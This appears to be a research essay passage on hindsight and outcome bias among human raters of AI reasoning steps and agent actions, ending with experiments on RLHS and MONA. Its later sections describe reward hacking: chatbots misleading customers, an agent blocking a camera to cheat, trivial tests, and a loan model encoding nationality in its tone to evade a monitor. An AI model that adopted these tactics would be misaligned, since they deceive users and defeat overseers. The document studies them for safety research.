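Two papers support the explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people tried to list four or 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Trying to list 12 increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives, as they might when concentrating hard, thought the known outcome was more likely than people who didn't contract them did.

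Independent replications of these experiments would be especially valuable because *Nature* reported in 2012 that Sanna had left the University of Michigan after another psychologist raised questions about some of his work. Until then, it seems sensible to ask judges for one or two alternatives and not to treat a long list as extra protection.

### Making judges answer for their judgments

Peters hopes that accountability will make real jurors less biased than volunteers in experiments, because jurors have to explain themselves to each other and face the judge, their families and their communities. The evidence is indirect, since it comes mainly from Tetlock's finding that accountability can make people's thinking more complex. More complex thinking might reduce hindsight bias, but it might also produce a more elaborate story about why the result was inevitable.

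The closest tests give little reason to expect accountability to work. Rewards and appeals for effort failed, so accountability should fail too if it works by making people try harder, though it has a better chance if it makes them consider objections. Peters cites a few studies in which discussion in groups of three to five slightly reduced hindsight bias, perhaps because other members suggested explanations that a person alone would have missed.

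A reviewer who reports to a grieving family or an angry board knows what they want to hear and may lean towards saying it. Reporting to someone who doesn't know the result could avoid this, but none of these experiments compared the two arrangements.

### When there is no result to hide

All of these remedies were designed for judges who know a result or will soon learn it. Some serve no purpose when no result exists, but others can be adapted to the result a judge expects. Most entries in the table are inferences from how each remedy is supposed to work.

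| Remedy | Needs a known result? | What a judge without a result could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the result | Yes | Nothing, since there is no result to ignore |
| Hiding the result | Yes | Nothing more, and the judge may still imagine one |
| Rating before the result arrives | Only to measure any later change | Record a forecast separately from the rating |
| Explaining other possible results | No | Explain more than one possible ending |
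| Comparing decisions | No | Compare options for the same situation |
| Accountability | No | Justify the rating to someone whose views are unknown |

A judge needs to estimate the odds to assess a decision, so replacing "ignore the result" with "ignore what you expect to happen" would be bad advice. Judges would instead need to consider how much the decision *changes* the odds and disregard how good the odds already were. That instruction is harder to follow, and the failure of simpler warnings suggests it might not help much.

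Explaining several possible outcomes is the correction with the best evidence. In Hirt and Markman's experiments on multiple explanation, people who explained two possible outcomes of a future event made less biased predictions than people who explained only one. The experiments measured predictions rather than ratings of decisions, but better predictions should help a judge whose ratings depend on them. The backfire effect could presumably occur here too, if a judge struggles to think of ways for a plan to succeed and concludes that it will probably fail.

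Comparing options side by side may also work better when the result is unknown. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of success, and two equally expensive options would raise it to 45% or 50%. A judge who favours the option with the better prospects will choose the second, which also adds more. Prospective outcome bias misleads people when they compare decisions with different starting points, and both options here start from 40%. However, if one option brings a vivid disaster to mind, seeing the two together might give that disaster even more weight, as it did with real outcomes in Sezer and colleagues' experiments.

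Recording a forecast can expose the bias, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose an engineer reviews two equally expensive repairs to equally valuable machines. The first raises the chance that a machine will last the year from 85% to 88%, and the engineer rates it 8 out of 10. The second raises the chance from 10% to 30%, and the engineer rates it 4. From the ratings alone, a manager can't tell whether the engineer thinks the second repair was a bad choice or just expects the machine to break down. If the engineer also writes down the chances with and without each repair, the manager can see that the lower-rated repair added 20 percentage points and the higher-rated one added three.

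A single forecast of success for each repair would not be enough, because 88% and 30% don't measure what either repair contributed. The forecasts may also be wrong, though the manager can check them against any later results. A bigger worry is that writing down a 30% chance of success could make the engineer dwell on the probable breakdown and rate the repair more harshly. Asking for the rating first might avoid this, but the engineer could then adjust the forecasts to justify the rating. An experiment that varied the order of the two questions would show which problem is worse.

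## What step raters are asked, and what the psychology predicts

Whether step raters need such remedies depends on what they judge. A rater can check whether a line of algebra follows from the previous one without imagining how the attempt will end, but can hardly avoid imagining the ending when deciding whether an AI agent is getting closer to its goal.

### Good and bad steps in mathematics

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, researchers at DeepMind asked people to rate a language model's solutions to school arithmetic problems. The raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's whole solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake". A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the model could not then reach the right answer "without undoing that step".

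The second part of this definition depends on the future, since a true step can still make the answer unreachable. But it requires only that success remain *possible*, so a step that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 10% would pass. Raters who have a reference solution to a school arithmetic problem also don't have to guess much about the future.

The researchers labelled every step before the first major mistake as correct and every step from there on as incorrect, so a single judgment determined all the labels for a solution. They obtained 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

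*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and three labels. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and any other step was negative. Raters saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one route.

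"Progress" leaves room for judgment. One solution in the data that OpenAI published from this project is for the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The first step restates the task, and the rater scored it 0, for neutral. The second proposes factoring both numbers into primes, which is how the reference solution works. The rater scored that 0 too, though another rater might well have called it progress. The third step got −1 because it has the factors of 200,000 wrong.

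But the choice between neutral and positive had little practical effect. Lightman and colleagues used the ratings to train a reward model, which scores new solutions, and had it pick the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. It picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time when they counted neutral steps as good, and 77.4% when they counted them as bad.

*VersaPRM* (2025) comes closer to judging decision quality. Its criteria for labelling synthetic solutions allow a good step to lead in the wrong direction "as long as it represents a logical approach". A rater who follows this rule won't mark down a sensible idea just because it fails.

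Raters can also pick up expectations from the material itself. In the second phase of their project, which produced about 95% of the labels, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current reward model had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13.2% of the solutions ended in a correct answer. A rater who noticed this would expect nearly every solution to fail before reading it. That expectation is accurate and a good reason to look hard for errors, but we can learn little from these ratings about how people judge a step when the outcome is uncertain.

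### Rating what an agent does

More recent schemes cover agents that operate phones, computers and code, so a step is often an action rather than a statement. *Mobile-R1* (2025) had annotators judge whether each phone action was effective, using the current screenshot and a description of the action. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled each of 2,264 computer actions as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, with close agreement.

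*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives raters much more detailed instructions. The raters followed agents through 305 computer tasks, each divided into subgoals such as opening a file or adding a slide. For every step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

Raters mark a subgoal feasible when success is still possible "if the model continues taking appropriate actions", so they are forecasting what a competent agent could do from that point. Progress requires an observable change, such as a new slide, and an attempt that changes nothing doesn't count. But raters who answer no to feasibility must also answer no to progress, so a mistaken forecast can remove credit for observable progress.

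Other researchers start from failures. Annotators for *Failure as a Process* (2026) reviewed complete records of 1,184 failed coding attempts, after a language model had drafted the labels. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) traced each failure back from the failing test to the steps that caused it.

| Scheme | What raters could use | What counts against a step |
|---|---|---|
| *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* | Whole solution and a reference solution | It is false, or the right answer is out of reach until someone undoes it |
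| Lightman and colleagues | Correct final answer, no reference solution | It is wrong, unreasonable or hard to verify |
| *Mobile-R1* | Current screenshot and a description of the action | The action is not effective |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent's whole record | It changes nothing useful, or the subgoal is infeasible |
| *CodeTracer* | Reference solution, failing test and a working copy of the environment | It led to the failure |

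Of these five groups, only the phone raters came close to judging steps without a result. The others had the right answer, the later steps, or both. So hindsight may be a bigger problem in published step ratings than raters imagining the result.

### Reward so far, or expected success?

Research on a related task shows that people think ahead when they judge part of an attempt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm uses their choices to infer what the agent should be rewarded for. Developers have usually assumed that people prefer the clip with more reward.

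Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt this. They imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points so far, but most people would presumably prefer its driving.

Their alternative scores a clip by how much it changes the agent's prospects. In a game without chance, the score is:

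$$\text{score} = \text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end}) - V(\text{start})$$

Here *V* is the total reward that perfect play would earn from a given position. A clip of perfect play scores zero, and any other clip scores below zero. Knox and colleagues call the shortfall *regret*.

Fifty people learned a game in which a delivery van gains points for reaching its destination and loses them for most moves and for hitting a sheep. They then made 1,812 choices between clips of the game. When the difference in reward between two clips was held constant, people still tended to prefer the one that improved the van's position more. The regret model also predicted their choices slightly better overall. The reported losses imply that it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the model based on reward so far and 50% for guessing.

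So people take expected success into account. A good step rater should give credit for the *change* in prospects, and the formula does this by subtracting the value of the starting position, so the result isn't evidence of bias. A rater with prospective outcome bias would subtract too little of the starting value. Knox and colleagues' main test can't detect this, because it combined the start and end values into a single difference. Their game also involved no chance, so nobody could make a good move and be unlucky.

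Misreading such choices can teach a system the wrong goal. In a chess example from Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), people may prefer clips in which the agent captures the opponent's queen because they expect the capture to lead to a win. An algorithm that assumes they care only about what happens in the clip could conclude that capturing queens is the goal of the game. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this kind of mistake.

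### Prediction 1: steps from promising positions get too much credit

Lewis and Simmons found that people would pay more to improve chances that were already good. If step raters hand out credit in the same way, their ratings might follow an adapted version of the formula for willingness to invest:

$$\text{rating} = (1 - w)(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}) + w \times p_{\text{after}}$$

The two probabilities are the rater's estimates of the chance of success before and after the step. An unbiased rater has a *w* of zero and rewards only the change. Suppose that *w* is 0.3, which is only an illustration since nobody has measured it for step raters. One step raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, and another raises it from 85% to 90%:

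$$\text{10\% to 30\%: } 0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.230$$

$$\text{85\% to 90\%: } 0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.90 = 0.305$$

The second step gets the higher rating although it contributes a quarter as much. As in the original formula, the rating equals the true contribution plus a bonus of *w* times the starting chance. The bonus is 0.03 for the first step and 0.255 for the second.

Taken literally, the formula also gives 0.17 to a step that *lowers* the chance of success from 90% to 80%, and only 0.13 to one that raises it from 10% to 20%. This is hard to believe. Lewis and Simmons tested only improvements, and they suggested that *w* is smaller for smaller improvements. Which step scores higher in the earlier example depends on whether *w* varies in this way. If *w* is the same for both steps, the second scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.2. But if *w* is 0.3 for the first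 step and below about 0.21 for the second, the first scores higher.

The bias would not affect a rater's choice among several possible next steps from one position, because each step would get the same bonus. One method in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* makes this kind of comparison, choosing the best of 96 candidate steps before moving on. The bias matters more when a system's reward is the sum of its ratings. If *w* did not shrink, an agent with an 85% chance of success would gain 0.255 for every extra step that achieved nothing, so training would encourage it to take useless steps in promising positions.

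Developers can build a similar error into automatic labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) estimates the chance of success at each point in an attempt and normally labels a step by the relative change. But it labels the first step positive if the estimated chance is at least 50%, so a useless first step on an easy problem gets a positive label, while an excellent one that raises the chance on a hard problem to 40% gets a negative label. The same threshold applies whenever the previous estimate was zero, so a step that raises the chance from 0% to 40% is also labeled negative. People who checked 450 labels corrected 46 of them.

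Researchers could test the prediction on human raters by first running a system many times from just before and just after each step, to estimate the chance of success at both points. They could then choose steps that change this chance by the same amount but from different starting levels. If ratings do not rise with the starting chance, the prediction is wrong.

Raters would need to know that a percentage point is worth the same across the whole scale. Otherwise, a rater who thinks about failures avoided could defend the order in the example, because the step from 85% to 90% removes a third of the remaining failures, while the step from 10% to 30% removes only 22%.

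### Prediction 2: instructions alone do not remove the bias

This prediction is based on evidence that warnings to disregard a known result have often failed. Baron and Hershey's participants let results affect their ratings even after writing that results should not matter. An instruction to credit only what a step adds is harder to follow than an instruction to ignore a result.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where they changed the question people answered about clips from the delivery game. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" did not bring choices significantly closer to the regret model.

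They tried the same change in a version with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision can end badly, and again found no significant improvement. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people think about where the vehicle ended up. But it moved their choices significantly towards decision quality, so the effect of a wording seems hard to predict without testing it.

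These null results are weak evidence, since each group had only nine or ten people. The questions were also about decision quality in general and did not mention starting positions.

Teaching people to calculate regret and having them practise with feedback worked better. Their choices fitted regret significantly better in the same game, but the effect did not carry over to a different game, about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a hard calculation and then a new game tired people out. They also point out that untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement and counts a little against the first prediction.

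Researchers could test the second prediction by telling half of the raters to credit only the change in prospects. The prediction would be refuted if the starting chance no longer affected those raters' scores but the step's real contribution still did, because the instruction alone would then have been enough to remove the bias. The scores must still reflect the step's contribution because an instruction that made raters give every step the same score would also remove the bias.

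### Prediction 3: raters disagree most where their forecasts differ

Two raters who want the same thing can rate a step differently if they expect it to lead to different outcomes. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, a person scores a clip by the reward in it plus their own estimate of the reward still to come, and that estimate can be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who thinks the robot will reappear on the right after leaving the left edge may like a move to the left, while a rater who thinks the left is a dead end will not.

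The model is theoretical, but agreement among Wang and colleagues' raters seems at first to support it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.987 for the subgoal a step targeted and 0.940 for completion, but 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility, the label that requires a forecast. In their example, the agent hasn't found a menu option. One rater may conclude that it doesn't exist, while another may expect it to be in a submenu.

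However, kappa is lower for the same rate of agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, and raters called about 85% of the targeted subgoals feasible. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that two raters agreed about feasibility 96% of the time and about progress 94% of the time. They may have disagreed at least as often about progress, which they were supposed to judge from what they could see. If new code adds a feature and a bug, for example, raters can reasonably disagree about whether it was progress, whatever they expect to happen next.

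*PRO-Step* (2026) reports a wider range of agreement for a system that searches for documents and reasons about them. In an audit, kappa was 0.82 for the system's answers, 0.52 for its searches and only 0.12 for its intermediate reasoning steps, which had to supply "new useful information". This fits the prediction, because whether information is useful depends on what the system does with it later. But the raters were apparently frontier language models rather than people, and reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

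Models may have forecasting biases of their own. Wang and colleagues' human raters called 15.3% of cases infeasible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, called 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Reasoning made its forecasts more optimistic, which resembles the finding that people consider an event more likely after explaining how it could happen, although the cause may be different.

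To test this properly, researchers would need to ask each rater for a forecast as well as a rating. If raters with different forecasts disagreed about steps no more than raters with similar forecasts, the prediction would fail. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because a confusing step is difficult both to rate and to forecast. Researchers could address this problem by changing the forecasts, for instance by telling only some raters that the system usually recovers from such positions.

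### Prediction 4: later steps make early errors look obvious

Fischhoff's students who knew an ending judged the facts that fitted it more relevant than other students did. Likewise, someone who has read the rest of an attempt should think its first error was easier to spot than it really was. Fischhoff compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which is much as *CodeTracer*'s annotators work. They start from the failing test, identify the step that produced the error, and trace it back through the earlier decisions that led to it.

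This is a good way to find the cause of a failure, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have known better at the time. *CodeTracer* includes one safeguard. When a setup step fails for an outside reason, such as a lost network connection, annotators mark it incorrect only if the agent chose an avoidable path, which they check in the working environment. But knowing where a path led can still make it look more avoidable.

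High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because they may share it. For *Failure as a Process*, two people reviewed every failed attempt and reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Both knew the attempts had failed and started from a draft by the same language model.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, kappa was 0.915 when raters looked for the first mistake in solutions to problems that the model usually got wrong, but 0.34 when they judged whether all the reasoning behind a correct final answer was sound. The researchers think that wrong answers tend to contain a clear mistake, while mistakes behind right answers are subtler. Hindsight could also contribute, since raters who see a wrong answer know there is a mistake to find. But the two tasks were different, and the raters' percentage agreement differed much less than the kappas,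 at 92% on the first task and 87% on the second.

Seeing later steps can also help raters find real errors, so a test has to separate finding an error from judging how obvious it was. One group could look for errors in the opening steps without seeing the rest. A second group could see the whole attempt and estimate how many of the first group found each error. If those estimates were accurate on average, later steps would not be causing hindsight bias. Fischhoff used a similar method when he had students guess the answers of others who did not know how the war had ended.

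Sometimes the rules themselves make a label depend on later events. Under Wang and colleagues' instructions, if an agent finishes a subgoal and then starts again with another method, only the completion in the final attempt counts. The same click can therefore earn credit in one record but not in another. This difference comes from the scoring rule rather than from rater error, but a developer who trains on such labels should know about it.

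### Prediction 5: raters scored on final results become forecasters

Suppose a company pays its step raters by the Brier score, comparing their ratings with how each attempt ended. A rater's best strategy is then to report the chance of success after the step. This means a *w* of 1 in the formula for ratings, so the step from 85% to 90% gets 0.90 and the step from 10% to 30% gets 0.30.

Yes-or-no ratings make this worse. A rater who wants to match the final result as often as possible should call a step good whenever success is more likely than not. That rater would call a blunder good when it cuts the chance of success from 90% to 60%, and an insight bad when it raises the chance from 10% to 40%.

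This prediction follows from the scoring rule if raters respond to it. The forecasting tournament offers some support, because people accountable for accuracy were more accurate than people accountable for their methods. But those people were asked to forecast, while step raters are told to judge the step, and some may do so even if it costs them money.

Most of the human schemes avoid the problem by checking raters' judgments against other people's. Lightman and colleagues admitted only raters who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Wang and colleagues sent work back if a reviewer disagreed with more than 5% of the steps. These checks could make raters copy the reviewers' habits, including any biases, but they give raters no direct reason to predict the result.

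Judging steps and forecasting results can also produce nearly the same scores. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* describes a model trained to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. The researchers were surprised that its scores matched human judgments of the steps better than they matched the final results it had learned from. They warn that this may be specific to their data. In school arithmetic, a solution with no mistakes so far will usually succeed, which isn't true of an agent with a hundred steps to go.

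An experiment could pay one group of raters for agreeing with final results and another for agreeing with expert judgments of the steps. The prediction would be wrong if the chance of success after a step affected both groups' ratings equally, after controlling for the step's contribution.

### Reasons to doubt the analogy

All five predictions apply findings about doctors, gamblers and jurors to raters, whose job is rather different. Most obviously, raters can often check a short step directly. If a step states that 7 × 8 is 54, a rater can tell it is wrong without considering where it might lead. Lightman and colleagues strengthened this advantage by having raters reject any step that was hard to verify.

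This objection is convincing for arithmetic and much of algebra. It is weaker for steps that contain no error, such as choosing a strategy, running a search or exploring a menu, which are common in an agent's work. In Wang and colleagues' records, only about 60% of steps made progress and about 11% completed a subgoal, so raters spent much of their time on actions that hadn't yet achieved anything.

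Step raters may also be more skilled than the participants in most psychology experiments. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* accepted only 21 of 91 candidates. Wang and colleagues' annotators had degrees and at least six months of experience with computer-use agents. Skill should make forecasts more accurate, which would reduce some disagreements. It is less clear whether skill reduces outcome bias, since the studies of senior doctors had mixed results.

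The strongest objection to the first prediction is that step raters aren't buying anything. If prospective outcome bias depends on people anticipating their own disappointment, raters may not have it at all. Groebe's mock jurors had no personal stake, and their verdicts still followed the flood damage they had imagined. But they were judging fault after a flood that had already happened.

Coarse labels might hide a small bias too. With only three labels, a rater may call both steps in the numerical example positive. The bias would then affect only steps near a boundary between labels. But adding raters would not remove the bias, because averaging cancels errors that differ between raters but not errors they share.

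Neither these rating schemes nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments varied a step's starting chance of success while holding its contribution fixed, so the first prediction rests mainly on studies of people making choices for themselves. Existing annotation methods could be adapted to test it. Wang and colleagues' annotators spent five to 20 hours on each task and already had to judge feasibility throughout. If they gave a probability of success before and after each step instead of a yes or no, researchers would have the forecasts that most of these tests need.

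## Experiments on predicted and observed results in AI training

The rating schemes described so far did not vary what raters knew about the result. Two research teams have studied the effects of varying it during AI training, and their recommendations seem to conflict. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend showing raters the results of an AI system's advice before they rate the advice. Farquhar and colleagues recommend having the rater predict the consequences, and not using the actual consequences to determine the reward.

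### A forecast the chatbot can change

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which television to buy and rates the conversation as soon as it ends. The customer doesn't yet know whether the television will be suitable, so the rating depends on a prediction. But most of what the customer knows about the television came from the chatbot. A chatbot trained on such ratings can therefore get higher ratings by making customers too optimistic.

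Liang and colleagues call the value behind such a rating the foresight value. They contrast it with a hindsight value, which uses a separate simulation of what happens next. In slightly simplified notation, the two are:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,EU(s, z)\,]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\,[\,EU(s, z)\,]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as which televisions have an 8K screen, and *z* is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *EU* is the customer's expected benefit, given *s* and what the customer will choose to do. The foresight value averages *EU* over the customer's beliefs *b* about the world, while the hindsight value averages it over a simulator's beliefs *P*, which depend on the simulator's own information *w* and not on the conversation.

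A made-up example shows why this matters. A customer needs an 8K screen, and a certain television has a 20% chance of having one. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving the shop is worth 0. An honest chatbot gives the true odds and the customer leaves, which scores 0 on both measures. A dishonest one persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, and the customer buys:

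$$\text{foresight: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

$$\text{hindsight: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

Foresight feedback rewards the lie, and hindsight feedback punishes it.

The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it put the chance of an 8K screen at 40%, the lie would still score −0.2. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's estimates, because nothing it tells the customer can affect them. But the chatbot could still exploit mistakes the simulator already makes. If the simulator put the chance at 60%, the lie would score 0.2, and training would teach the chatbot to push customers towards whatever the simulator overrates.

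The simulation also has to run for long enough. If a benefit one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much, then stopping after *N* steps can distort the comparison between two systems by at most:

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

The rewards at each step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. If that range is one unit and γ is 0.9, the limit on the error from stopping early falls from 9 units when *N* is zero to about 0.05 when *N* is 50. The limit doesn't cover the simulator's errors in the first 50 steps, which can be much larger.

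### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers choosing between three products. The chatbot had access to each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model provided all the training feedback by playing the customer, simulating the result of the purchase and judging which of two shops had given better service. In the foresight condition, the simulated customer judged the shops straight after the conversations. In the hindsight condition, it was first told whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

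The researchers scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

With foresight feedback, one version of Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18. Most of this benefit remained when the chatbot's own small model, a much weaker simulator, simulated the results in place of the larger one, with true utility at 0.12.

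The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot, this time built on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people recruited online. Each person used one chatbot in one of ten shopping scenarios, choosing questions from a menu and reading replies the chatbot had generated beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, as a measure of regret.

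| Feedback used in training | Rating before the result | Rating after the result | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the result, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. For the chatbot trained on foresight feedback, these early ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

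Outcome bias might explain part of the later drop from 3.74 to 2.65, but here the result was mostly fair evidence. The chatbot had the product details, so a television without the promised screen strongly suggests that the chatbot had misled the customer. In Baron and Hershey's terms, the result revealed Actor Information. True utility, which doesn't depend on anyone's rating, also improved.

The inference is weaker for features the chatbot itself had no information about. A customer who heard an honest "I don't know", took a chance and was disappointed might still blame the chatbot. Such bad luck would mostly average out over thousands of training examples, but if raters punish failures more than they reward successes, the system would learn to be too cautious.

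The evidence that the simulated judge resembles real people is also weaker than it appears. In a separate study, 30 people evaluated each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, but this result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. The model's shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

These experiments cover shopping conversations, not reasoning steps. One look shows whether a television has an 8K screen, but a step in a proof or a coding task can't be labelled that way, because its result depends on everything the system does afterwards.

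Hindsight feedback also failed in one case where a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, but Option A cost $950 and Option B cost $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that only Option A met the requirement. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so the result looked fine even though the customer had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot's statement was false. They point out that the customer learned only about the dishwasher they bought. In some of their simulations, the judge saw full information about the products, which should expose this kind of false claim.

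### Keeping results out of the reward

Farquhar and colleagues worry about a different kind of reward hacking, in which an early step sets up a reward that arrives later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives each step credit for the rewards that follow. An agent that disables a monitor at step 3 and gets a higher reward at step 10 as a result learns to disable monitors, even if every step looks harmless to the overseer.

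Their method, MONA, trains the agent to choose each action only for the reward attached to that action:

$$\text{reward for a step} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward from the task, and $r^A$ is non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent still learns to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see beforehand why they should help.

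One experiment used a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, and the game ends when a camera sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. An honest solution that takes six moves would earn 0.94 points, while a cheat that takes 15 moves would earn 1.85.

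Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from how valuable each position would be to an agent that behaved as intended. With this perfect overseer, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box and stopped. Agents trained to optimize over longer horizons learned to block the camera.

Real overseers make mistakes, so the researchers added random errors to the approval. The larger the errors, the further ahead the agent had to optimize to do the task well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizon, but a developer who doesn't know what the cheating looks like can't easily find that horizon. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval, so a sufficiently bad overseer may be less safe than none.

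The coding experiment in the same paper is a more encouraging example of imperfect approval. A language model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and had to run it against those tests. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but ignored whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and a program that did little more than pass it. With MONA and the same ratings, it wrote better programs, as measured by tests it had not seen.

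These errors were either random or blind spots that the experimenters chose. Human raters may share systematic errors, such as giving extra credit to steps that start from promising positions. That bias should do less harm under MONA than in ordinary training, because the agent compares only actions that start from the same position. In the grid world, the approval for each action was the value of the position after it, with nothing subtracted for the starting position. A human who rated steps this way would seem extremely biased, but the agent still learned the right behaviour.

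A mistaken forecast is more dangerous because it changes which action looks best. If an overseer thinks a useful search will fail, training will discourage the search, and the overseer will not learn of the mistake from any later success.

### An overseer that has to learn

Perfect approval can be calculated only in a toy world. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval from two simple statistical models trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an attempt would end as intended, and the other the probability that it would end in cheating. The approval for a step was the difference between the two probabilities.

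| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from the original project's released data rather than rerunning that training. The best run with learned approval had no cheating, but it rarely completed the task.

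This result is very weak evidence about safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Blocking a camera takes some skill, so an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage it. Heath acknowledges that the learned approval may have been too weak a signal to teach the agent anything. With more training, the agent might learn the task, learn to cheat, or do neither.

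The learned overseer also needed examples labelled as cheating. MONA is supposed to help when nobody can recognize the cheating, so a better test would train the overseer only on examples of what people want.

### When a result gets into the approval

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results, which the grid world experiments did not test, with a language model that assessed invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. A second model penalized summaries that referred to nationality.

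The researchers rigged the data so that cheating would pay. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time (Welsh applicants should be accepted and English ones rejected). With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was:

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

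Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than that. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone and then reject them based on that tone. For example, it called a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio "very low", but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

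The researchers then kept the one-step training but changed how they calculated approval for the summary. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The trained model soon began to signal nationality through tone again, because the tone influenced the frozen copy's decision. The signaling no longer depended on the trained model making the later decision itself.

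The penalty probably didn't cause the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid them in its tone. The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality. The finding about approval based on results doesn't depend on whether the penalty caused the secrecy.

Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline gradually as approval depends more on results. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Further along, the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, or lets the agent do so. At the other end, the overseer observes the real result and rewards it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not test the whole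 range.

A middle option is to have someone more capable make the prediction, but even a pure forecast can reward cheating if it predicts the score and not whether the plan is good. Suppose the overseer sets up a betting market on whether the loan model will score well. Traders might notice the hidden signals and bet, correctly, on a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why.

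### Can the system change the result?

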